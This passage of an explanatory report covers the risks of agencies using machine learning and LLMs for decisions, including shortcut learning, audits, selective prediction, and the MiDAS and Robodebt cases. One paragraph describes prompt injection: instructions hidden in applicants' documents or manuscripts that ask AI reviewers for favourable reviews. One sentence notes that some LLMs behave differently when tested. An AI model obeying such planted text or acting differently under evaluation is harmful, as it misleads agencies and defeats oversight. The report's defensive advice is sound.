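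*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, describes the same problem in models designed to infer a tumour's genetic features from a microscope image. Some of these features tend to occur together, so a model can predict one by recognising another. A University of Warwick press release from March 2026, *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, reports that accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at patients who were alike in the related feature. For some tasks the models reached just over 80% accuracy, compared with about 75% for a prediction from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record. A drug company that used such a model to choose trial participants might enrol many patients who lacked the mutation its drug targets.

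General-purpose models take shortcuts too. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 multiple-choice medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying picture. GPT-5 got 66% right with the picture and 38% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without the picture fell to 20%, so it had probably been relying on familiar combinations of question and answers. Some of the questions may also have been in its training data. Developers have released stronger models since, but an agency that tests any LLM on the agency's own published decisions should consider whether the outcomes were in the model's training data. Some LLMs also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

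An enforcement agency can easily check for shortcuts. If most of its proven fraud cases came from one investigation unit, the model may have learned to recognise that unit's paperwork rather than signs of fraud. Measuring accuracy separately within each unit would expose this.

### Missing outcomes

An agency mostly learns the truth about cases it acted on, not about the medicines it refused or the files nobody flagged. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same gap in hiring. An employer sees how its staff perform, but that record doesn't support conclusions about the kinds of applicants it has always turned away.

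The hypothetical agency described earlier has 10,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent, and its model flags 670 claims, including 180 of the frauds. The table shows what happens if the model's sensitivity halves to 45%, or if the amount of fraud halves instead.

| | Sensitivity halves | Fraud halves |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 580 | 585 |
| Frauds among the flagged claims | 90 | 90 |
| Frauds missed | 110 | 10 |

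The agency's records contain only the first two rows, which are almost identical, so managers could conclude that they were deterring fraud when fraudsters had found a way past the model. The agency could tell the difference by checking 500 randomly chosen unflagged claims. It would find about six frauds if fraudsters were getting past the model, and probably one or none if they were being deterred. Without such checks, retraining can make the problem worse, because if the agency labels every uninvestigated claim as honest, the next model will learn to treat claims like those 110 as honest.

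The sepsis study can also miss some of the model's errors. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed does not count as an error. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which would make the patient a recorded case and make the model look more accurate. The researchers think this effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

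They also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. A threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases there would catch about 42% of all cases.

### How people respond to a model

People who know that a model will assess them have a reason to change the information it receives. Suppose 90% of honest claimants and 30% of fraudulent ones can produce a letter from a landlord. If 2% of all claims are fraudulent, only 0.7% of claims with a letter are. Once fraudulent claimants learn that a letter helps and 80% of them obtain one, the figure rises to 1.8%, and the letter is almost useless as evidence. The model will still lower its estimate of fraud for claims with a letter until someone retrains it.

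*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) documents the manipulation of a poverty score in Colombia. The government calculated the score from a household survey and used it to decide who could receive social benefits. After local officials obtained the formula, a suspiciously large number of households began to score just on the eligible side of the cut-off. The officials themselves seem to have been behind much of the manipulation. The score was a simple points formula, but a machine learning score with a known cut-off creates the same temptation.

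Keeping the criteria secret slows this adaptation, but it also makes it harder for an honest claimant to contest a decision. Secrecy works less well against a large firm, which can learn what a regulator's model responds to from its many dealings with the agency. Some adaptation is welcome, such as when a waste producer finds out that untrained staff raise its risk score and then trains them. Agencies do best with inputs that are hard to fake, such as payroll data that employers report directly.

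LLMs can also fail because they receive both the agency's instructions and the applicant's documents as text, and may follow an instruction that an applicant has planted in a document. A person reading the same document may not see the instruction. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research manuscripts, by authors from 14 institutions, that contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review the work favourably. Nikkei's report did not establish how often the instructions worked.

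A drug application can run to many thousands of pages, so a regulator can't count on staff to notice such a passage. The danger is greater if the LLM can also take actions. A reviewer may still question a summary that praises a weak trial, but an agent that can release a payment might do so before anyone reads its output. An agency can limit the damage by preventing any model that reads outside documents from approving or paying anything.

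### When the supplier changes the model

An agency that uses a supplier's model over the internet doesn't always control which version it gets. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, though the product's name stayed the same. This was one narrow task, and the June version did better on some others. But a customer who had tested the March version on that task would have had no reason to expect the drop.

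Suppliers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a while, then withdraw it. The agency's validation report then covers a model that is no longer available.

An update can do harm even if average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each get 200 of 10,000 claims wrong, with no claim in common. The update then wrongly decides 200 claims that the old version would have decided correctly, and any precautions the agency designed for the old version's weaknesses stop working. The agency can find these cases by running both versions on the same claims. If each claim has a yes-or-no answer, experts need to examine only the 400 on which the versions differ. The agency needs access to both versions at once to do this, so its contract should require notice of updates and a period when both are available.

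### Approving changes in advance

A US medical device manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Developers who plan to retrain a model regularly could therefore have to file one application after another. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which covers a range of future changes in advance. Two years later, the agency issued final guidance on what such a plan should contain.

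The plan first describes the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol then explains how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. Finally, an impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

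A hypothetical device, for example, looks for eye disease in photographs from one make of camera. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it for a second make and release the new version without another application, but only if that version reaches 90% sensitivity on a fresh set of photographs from the second camera and does no worse than before on photographs from the first. Adapting the device to detect a different disease would need a new application, because changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use.

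If a plan compared each update only with the one before and allowed a loss of one percentage point in sensitivity each time, ten updates could take a device from 95% to 85% without any of them failing. Comparing every update with the version the FDA first reviewed prevents this. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, a manufacturer that tries 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

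These plans apply to medical devices, not to the software that agencies use themselves. An agency could still write one for its own model, which would force it to decide in advance which updates need a full new test.

### What recalls show

Recalls give some idea of how often authorised products turn out to have faults. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled. Some had been recalled more than once, bringing the total to 182 recalls. About 43% of these came within 12 months of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that reach the market by the same route.

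That route, known as 510(k), usually requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It does not require a trial that follows new patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

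Skipping clinical tests may not have caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch early, but these companies may also sell more complicated equipment or be better at detecting faults. Not every recall involved the AI. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, and physical or biochemical hazards for 27. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

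The count may also understate failures. It leaves out faults that nobody noticed and software fixes that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, and the newest devices had little time to fail. Lee and colleagues propose requiring tests on new patients, or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

### Monitoring

When true outcomes arrive late, an agency can track the mix of incoming cases, the amount of missing information, the share of cases flagged, the model's confidence scores and how often staff overrule it. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, though the cause may be harmless. Stable figures do not prove that the model is still accurate, because a change in the law can make its answers wrong without changing the figures. Complaints can also reveal errors, but mainly wrongful refusals and underpayments.

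To measure the error rate itself, the agency has to check the model's answers. Suppose the error rate was 1% at launch and the agency wants to know if it doubles. Experts could decide 850 randomly chosen cases afresh, and the agency could raise an alarm if the model got 14 or more of them wrong. If the error rate were still 1%, the model would make eight or nine errors on average, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 5%. At 2%, it would make 17 errors on average, and the alarm would go off about 80% of the time. An audit of 200 cases with a similar false-alarm risk would detect the doubling only about 37% of the time.

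A large benefits agency could afford such an audit every month. An inspectorate might spend much of its annual budget on 850 thorough inspections of randomly chosen sites. A drug regulator that makes 50 decisions a year would need 17 years to collect 850 cases.

An audit counts wrong decisions, so even a good one finds harm only after it has begun. If an agency decides 10,000 claims a month and its error rate rises from 1% to 2%, it makes 100 extra wrong decisions every month. If the audit samples one month's claims and takes two more months to complete, the agency will have made 300 extra wrong decisions by the time the results arrive, and the first audit has a one-in-five chance of missing the problem.

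An agency can catch some faults earlier by running a new model alongside the existing process and not using its answers until experts have checked a sample. The hospitals in the sepsis study could not do this because they depended on the alerts to care for patients. Such a trial also covers only the period before launch, so if the caseload changes a year later, the first evidence of a fault will be decisions that have already taken effect.

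## Can a model tell which cases need a person?

Selective prediction is meant to stop some of a model's errors before they take effect. The model decides only the cases where its confidence is high enough, and a person at the agency decides the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who weighed the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of declining to answer.

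Two figures measure how well this works. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective error is its error rate on those cases.

Suppose a model would get 500 of 10,000 cases wrong. The agency ranks the cases by the model's confidence and lets it decide the 6,000 it is surest of, which include 30 errors. Coverage is 60% and selective error is 0.5%. Staff receive the other 4,000 cases, including the 470 that the model would have got wrong. The agency could also draw the line elsewhere:

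| Cases the model decides | Coverage | Its errors | Selective error | Errors avoided by passing cases to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40% | 10 | 0.25% | 490 |
| 6,000 | 60% | 30 | 0.5% | 470 |
| 7,000 | 70% | 60 | 0.86% | 440 |
| 8,000 | 80% | 120 | 1.5% | 380 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 500 | 5% | 0 |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pick a point on it. An agency can set a limit on selective error and look for the highest coverage that meets it, or it can fix the coverage and accept the resulting error. If an agency only has enough staff to review 3,000 of these cases, that limit fixes its coverage, and its selective error will be 0.86%.

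Selective error also leaves out the mistakes staff make. Staff receive the cases that are hard for the model, and many of these will be hard for people too. If staff got 3% of their 4,000 cases wrong, they would make 120 errors, compared with the model's 30, and the whole process would have an error rate of 1.5%.

### Why good calibration is not enough

The example works because the model's confidence is usually lower when it is wrong. Suppose another model also gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, but its confidence is 97% in half of the cases and 93% in the other half, and its accuracy in each half matches exactly. This model is perfectly calibrated, but the 6,000 cases with the highest confidence contain about 220 errors, or 3.7%. No confidence threshold would bring its selective error below 3%.

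Whether a model can tell which cases need a person depends on its discrimination, or how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The first model's discrimination is roughly 0.9, compared with GPT-5.5's 0.72 on the airline tasks. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a model with a discrimination of 0.72 and 500 errors would have about 150 of those errors among its 6,000 surest cases, a selective error of 2.5%. The lack of progress in discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues found on GAIA is therefore worrying.

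Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with an ideal one that is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. An ideal model with 95% accuracy could decide 9,500 of 10,000 cases without error. Real models fall short partly because the information in the file isn't enough to predict some cases, and partly because they rank cases badly. The usual methods of improving calibration do little to improve the ranking. If a developer lowers every 99% confidence score to 96% and every 95% to 90%, the same cases will still be at the top.

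A different measure of confidence can change the ranking of cases. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tried two measures with a network that classifies photographs. One was the score of the network's top-scoring answer. The other was how much that score varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. When they kept only the 60% of photographs with the highest confidence, the error rate was 10% with the first measure and more than 20% with the second.

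Calibration still matters, because an agency can weigh the cost of a review against the harm from an error in each case only if the model's stated probabilities are about right. Poor calibration for a rare group can also be a sign that setting aside uncertain cases may not help. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a model on 25 clinical conditions and found that setting aside the uncertain cases often failed to improve its results. Results tended to improve least, or get worse, where the model was badly calibrated for patients who had the condition. A fraud model could fail in the same way if it were very confident that many fraudulent claims were honest.

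### Choosing the threshold

An agency can choose the confidence threshold with a procedure like the one Geifman and El-Yaniv propose:

1. Set aside cases with known answers that played no part in building the model.
2. Rank them by the model's confidence and choose several thresholds to try.
3. At each threshold, count the cases the model would decide and its errors, and calculate an upper confidence bound on selective error.
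4. Keep the threshold with the highest coverage whose upper bound is within the agency's limit.

If the model would decide n of the held-out cases and get e of them wrong, the 95% upper bound is the error rate b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to e) [n! ÷ (j!(n − j)!)] × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

The upper bound b is the error rate at which there is only a 5% chance of seeing e or fewer errors. With 3 errors in 1,000 accepted cases, the observed rate is 0.3% and the upper bound is just under 0.78%.

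That bound is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. An agency that tries ten is more likely to find one that looks good by luck. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, which leaves 0.5% for each. The bound for 3 errors in 1,000 then rises to about 1.1%, so a threshold that would meet a 1% limit if tested alone would fail as one of ten. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the number of attempts low by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds, so 5,000 held-out cases require only 13 attempts.

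Suppose the 10,000 cases in the table are the held-out ones, and the agency tries all five thresholds with a 1% limit on the error rate. After the correction, the upper bound is 0.76% at 60% coverage and 1.15% at 70%. The agency should choose 60%, even though the model's observed error rate at 70% was 0.86%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their network was about 93.5% accurate when it had to classify every image. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence, on the cases the network decided. On held-out test images, it decided 79% of cases with an error rate of 0.92%. But those images came from the same collection as the ones used to set the threshold. A benefits agency would use last year's claims to set a threshold for this year's, and distribution shift could invalidate the error bound.

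A strict limit also requires many labelled cases, because only those the model decides count towards the bound. At 60% coverage, an agency would need about 5,000 labelled cases to get the 2,995 error-free decisions required to show that selective error is below 0.1%.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is a related method that controls the average error. Its original version works for any error measure that can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. One such measure is the share of all cases that the model both decides and gets wrong. To keep this share at or below α, the agency uses the lowest threshold at which

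(errors among the held-out cases + 1) ÷ (number of held-out cases + 1) ≤ α

With 10,000 held-out cases and an α of 0.5%, the model may make up to 49 errors. This error rate is a share of all cases, including those passed to staff, so selective error, which counts only the cases the model decides, will be higher. If the model decides 6,600 cases and makes 49 errors, its selective error is 0.74%.

Selective error itself doesn't always fall as the threshold gets stricter. If a model decides 1,000 cases with 5 errors and a stricter threshold removes 100 cases that it had right, its selective error rises from 0.5% to 0.56%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly with measures like this, and gives a version that allows for it. The guaranteed limit becomes

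α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] ÷ (n + 1)

where n is the number of held-out cases and E[K] is the average value of K, the furthest the threshold can move down the ranked list when one case is left out. If that average were five places, with 10,000 held-out cases and an α of 1%, the guaranteed limit would be about 1.1%. Angelopoulos expects K to be small for models that rank cases reasonably well.

Conformal risk control guarantees the limit only on average, across new cases and all the held-out samples the agency might have drawn. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a threshold with a selective error above the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method caps the probability of this happening. Conformal risk control also assumes exchangeability, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out. Roughly, this means that a new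 case could just as well have been one of the held-out ones.

A limit on the average error also doesn't protect each person or subgroup. Suppose a model decides 6,000 cases with 30 errors, but 15 of those errors fall on 300 self-employed claimants. Their error rate is 5%, and everyone else's is about 0.3%. The overall selective error is still 0.5%, so the model would meet a 1% limit. Researchers are working on methods that control the error within groups, as in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026).

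*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) states that its guarantees don't extend to cases the model leaves undecided, which need human review or a more specialised model.

### Language models that decline to answer

LLMs can abstain too, but the way developers score them may discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this general point and compares training the model itself to choose between answering and abstaining with leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show.

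On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the selector let through more answers on average than an existing confidence filter, and fewer of them were wrong. The researchers don't claim that it abstains reliably across datasets. This is a serious gap for a regulator, whose files will look very little like trivia questions.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested LLMs on many kinds of questions that they should decline to answer. The models did almost perfectly on one set of unanswerable questions but almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out necessary information. Training models to reason at greater length improved their accuracy but made them worse at abstaining. The models included GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, so current ones may do better. Missing information is common in benefit claims, but an agency can use ordinary software to check that a claim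 includes every required document before passing it to the LLM.

Vendors' figures for abstention can mislead buyers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that plain accuracy counts an abstention as a mistake, while a hallucination rate counts it as a right answer. The error rate among answered questions ignores abstentions. If one product answers half of all questions with 1% errors and another answers 90% with 2% errors, the first may have a lower error rate only because it abstains more often. A fair comparison requires both products' error rates when they answer the same share of questions.

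### A test in breast cancer screening

Medical screening offers better evidence because researchers can follow patients to learn who had the disease. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from a society of radiologists, describes a Dutch study of about 41,000 past mammograms. Two radiologists normally read every exam in the Dutch screening programme. Sarah Verboom and her colleagues used half the exams to set thresholds and the other half to test what would have happened if AI had decided the cases it classed as certain.

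The AI would have decided 38% of the exams alone. The whole process would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read everything, and it would have called back slightly fewer women for further tests. Among the exams the AI classified with high confidence, its sensitivity was 85.4%, against 88.9% for the radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. With high confidence, it would have classified as cancer-free one exam in which the radiologists had found cancer.

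The AI gave each exam a score for the probability of cancer and a separate measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty measure made a large difference. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that sending the exams with the highest cancer scores to radiologists, without considering uncertainty, would have required them to read 91% of exams to get similar results.

The study used past exams from a single screening unit, taken on one manufacturer's machines. It couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the uncertain cases, or how much time they would save. If the uncertain cases take longer to read, reading 38% fewer exams would save less than 38% of the hours.

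The AI would have called back about 19% of the recalled women without a radiologist checking their exams. Verboom suggested that it may be more acceptable for radiologists to check those cases as well. The AI could then still send a woman home without a radiologist seeing her exam, but a radiologist would have to check the exam before she was called back.

### Machines that may only grant or clear

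A benefits agency can use the same one-sided design by letting a model grant claims but leaving every refusal to a person, and some agencies already do something like this. Suppose a model grants 5,000 of 10,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. At the costs assumed earlier, $1,000 for a wrongful approval and $50 for a review, the agency saves $250,000 on reviews and loses $50,000 to errors. It comes out ahead even if reviewers would have caught all 50.

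The design has to prevent partial refusals as well. If the model awards $80 a week to someone who is due $100, it has in effect refused them $20. People whose claims go to staff also wait longer, and they may come mostly from certain groups. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. The agency also needs to check a random sample of the automatic approvals to find overpayments.

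A low selective error can be misleading for a model that clears people or firms of suspicion. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a tool that cleared 6,000 of 10,000 claims at random would be wrong about only 2% of the claims it cleared, yet it would let through 60% of the frauds. An agency should therefore also limit the share of frauds or violations that the model may clear. This limit matters even more in cancer screening, where over 99% of mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*.

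A Spanish trial tested one-sided clearing on 31,301 women. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the AI classed low-risk exams as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. For comparison, two radiologists also read every exam in the usual way. The AI process reduced radiologists' workload by 64% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for the usual process. But it failed the trial's non-inferiority test for the share of women called back, which rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. About seven more women were called back for each extra cancer found.

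The higher detection rate doesn't show that the clearances were safe, because extra cancers that radiologists found with the AI's help could offset any that the AI wrongly cleared. Cancers that both processes missed come to light only later. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women counted cancers that appeared between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These results are reassuring about AI support, but at least one radiologist still read every exam.

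How safely a model can clear cases by itself depends heavily on how common the condition is. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* evaluated software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The software caught 62 of 64 abnormal images and correctly classed 346 of 458 normal ones. If it had cleared X-rays by itself, it would have cleared 67% of them (its coverage), and about 0.6% of those cleared would have been abnormal (its selective error). With only 64 abnormal images, though, the true share of abnormal X-rays it misses could be as high as 9.5%.

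The same article cites a Danish study in which similar software had a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 28%. About 72% of the X-rays in that study were abnormal. Of 1,000 such X-rays, the software would clear 78 normal ones and six or seven abnormal ones, so about one clearance in 13 would be wrong. If only 10% of X-rays were abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about one wrong clearance in 280. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of abnormal X-rays between 1% and 20%.

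These figures also depend on what counts as normal, which *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists among the unresolved issues in Britain. Software may flag an old rib fracture that a radiologist wouldn't mention. An agency that clears firms automatically would likewise have to decide whether a late form counts as a violation.

One-sided automation is less useful in product approval, because a wrongful approval can injure thousands of people. A drug regulator could use it for small parts of an application, as the ICH M7 guideline in effect already allows for some impurities.

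## What happened where case-by-case review was removed?

Some public bodies have let a machine's output take effect before anyone checked it. In Michigan and Australia, this led to huge numbers of false debts. A Dutch model contributed to a similar scandal, even though a civil servant nominally reviewed its flags. But clinics also use software that examines eyes without a doctor, and Canada lets a computer approve part of a visa application.

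### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with wage records from their employers. When the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply in time, or gave an answer the system treated as wrong, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without staff involvement. The claimant then had to repay the money with a penalty of up to four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest.

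The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed about 22,000 of the cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% were wrong, so these findings had a positive predictive value of only 7%. This error rate doesn't measure how many real frauds the system missed. It also doesn't mean that 93% of these people had received the right amount. Fraud requires intent, so someone who made an honest mistake could be innocent of fraud and still owe money.

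Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) separately reports that the fraud finding did not stand in 92% of appeals. People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so an error rate based on appeals will usually be too high. The state's review is better evidence because it also covered people who had never appealed.

MiDAS seems to have relied mainly on fixed rules. One of its contractors supplied fraud-analytics software, so a machine-learning score may have helped select cases, but a programmed rule turned a mismatch in the records into a finding of fraud. That rule could detect that two records disagreed, but not whether anyone had lied.

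Sometimes the agency's own calculation created the disagreement. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed fraud findings in which staff had played some part. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging assigns them $462 in every week, so they appear to have hidden earnings throughout the claim.

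By the end of its review, the agency had reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 made with some staff involvement. Staff may have prevented some errors or may have handled different cases, but 44% is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud.

The agency does not seem to have measured the accuracy of these findings before they took effect. Claimants had to prove their innocence, and many never got a fair chance to do so. Questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. Open Minds reports that the state auditor found the notices inadequate, which kept people from appealing in time. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action. Bridge Michigan reports that the state had designed MiDAS to run without human oversight and has chosen Deloitte to replace it under a $78 million contract.

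### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. It also used a fixed calculation and no machine learning. The tax office knew how much each benefit recipient had earned in a year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight. If they had reported less while on benefits, it calculated a debt.

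A student might earn A$26,000 in half a year of work, then spend the other half on benefits with no earnings. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight. In a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The scheme would then calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the student would get a bill for A$5,850 despite having reported everything correctly.

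*Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme, explains that averaging works badly for anyone without standard full-time hours. Students were especially vulnerable because the tax and academic years don't coincide.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that officials had received legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began. The scheme nevertheless ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

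Before Robodebt, staff could ask an employer for payroll records when the figures didn't match. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find the payslips, sometimes from years earlier, and if they didn't respond, the department could treat the averaged income as correct. Some recipients appealed, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the appeals tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous decisions. But each decision bound the department only in that case, so it could accept the loss and keep using averaging on everyone else.

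The government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Cancelling the debts did not require working out who had been overpaid, so there is no error rate to compare with Michigan's.

### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality.

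Officially, the authority had kept case-by-case review. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that a civil servant had to check each high-risk application by hand but was not told why the model had given it a high score. They could look for mistakes in the family's paperwork but had no way to judge whether the score was reasonable.

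The model was only one cause of the harm. For years, the authority also applied a harsh recovery rule under which parents who couldn't account for a few hundred euros of childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, perhaps €10,000. Parents had to produce the documents that would clear them. A Politico article in the AI Incident Database describes tens of thousands of families pushed into poverty and more than a thousand children taken into foster care. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

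The Dutch data protection authority found the tax office's approach unlawful and discriminatory, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The authority later wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms. Nobody seems to have published the share of flagged families who had claimed too much, so the case provides little evidence of the model's accuracy, though even an accurate model would not have justified the recovery rule.

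We can learn far more from these failures about the burden of proof than about machine learning. Suppose a system wrongly accuses 1,000 people, 150 of them appeal and win, and the other 850 penalties stand. If the agency counts every unchallenged penalty as correct, it will calculate an error rate of 15% when the true rate is 100%. If the agency had needed evidence from an employer before it could impose a penalty, most of the false accusations would have ended without one.

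### Eye screening without a doctor

LumineticsCore, the retinal software that the FDA authorised in 2018, went through a much more demanding test. In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic eye disease at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the software's photographs after a short training course. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded those images without knowing the software's result. This reference standard could therefore reveal disease that the software's photographs didn't show.

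The software achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the researchers' targets of 85% and 82.5%. It could grade the images of 96.1% of participants. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below the target. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, which makes the reading centre's independence important.

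Suppose clinics screen 1,000 people with gradable images, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software would refer 87 of those 100, along with 84 healthy people. The other 829 would be told to come back in a year, and 13 of them, or about one in 64, would have the disease.

Many patients would never otherwise see an eye specialist, which makes it easier to accept that the software misses 13 of every 100 cases. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes, described in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-Up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth*. Everyone in the group given the AI exam at their diabetes clinic completed it within six months, compared with 22% of the group referred to an eye specialist. If those rates applied to adults, a specialist who never made a mistake would find 22 of every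 100 cases, and the software would find about 87.

Results from routine care have been less consistent. *Validation of Automated Screening for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy* (van der Heijden, Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested an earlier version of the software on 1,415 people in a Dutch diabetes programme. Only 898 of them (63%) had images that passed both the software's quality check and the experts'. On the same images, the software's sensitivity for disease that needed a referral was 91% under one grading system and 68% under another. The two systems place the boundary between mild and referable disease differently, so even for this unusually well-defined question, the right answer depends on which definition is used.

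If the software can't grade a patient's images, it doesn't give a reassuring result, and the patient should see an eye specialist if new photographs don't help. The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's performance when clinics use it as intended. This liability also gives the company a reason not to let clinics use the product on patients it was never tested on.

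### Chest X-rays with no radiologist

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which allows it to be sold in Europe. ChestLink writes the final report on chest X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence and leaves all others to a radiologist. Before it reports alone, a hospital runs it on past X-rays, and radiologists then check its reports on new patients for a time.

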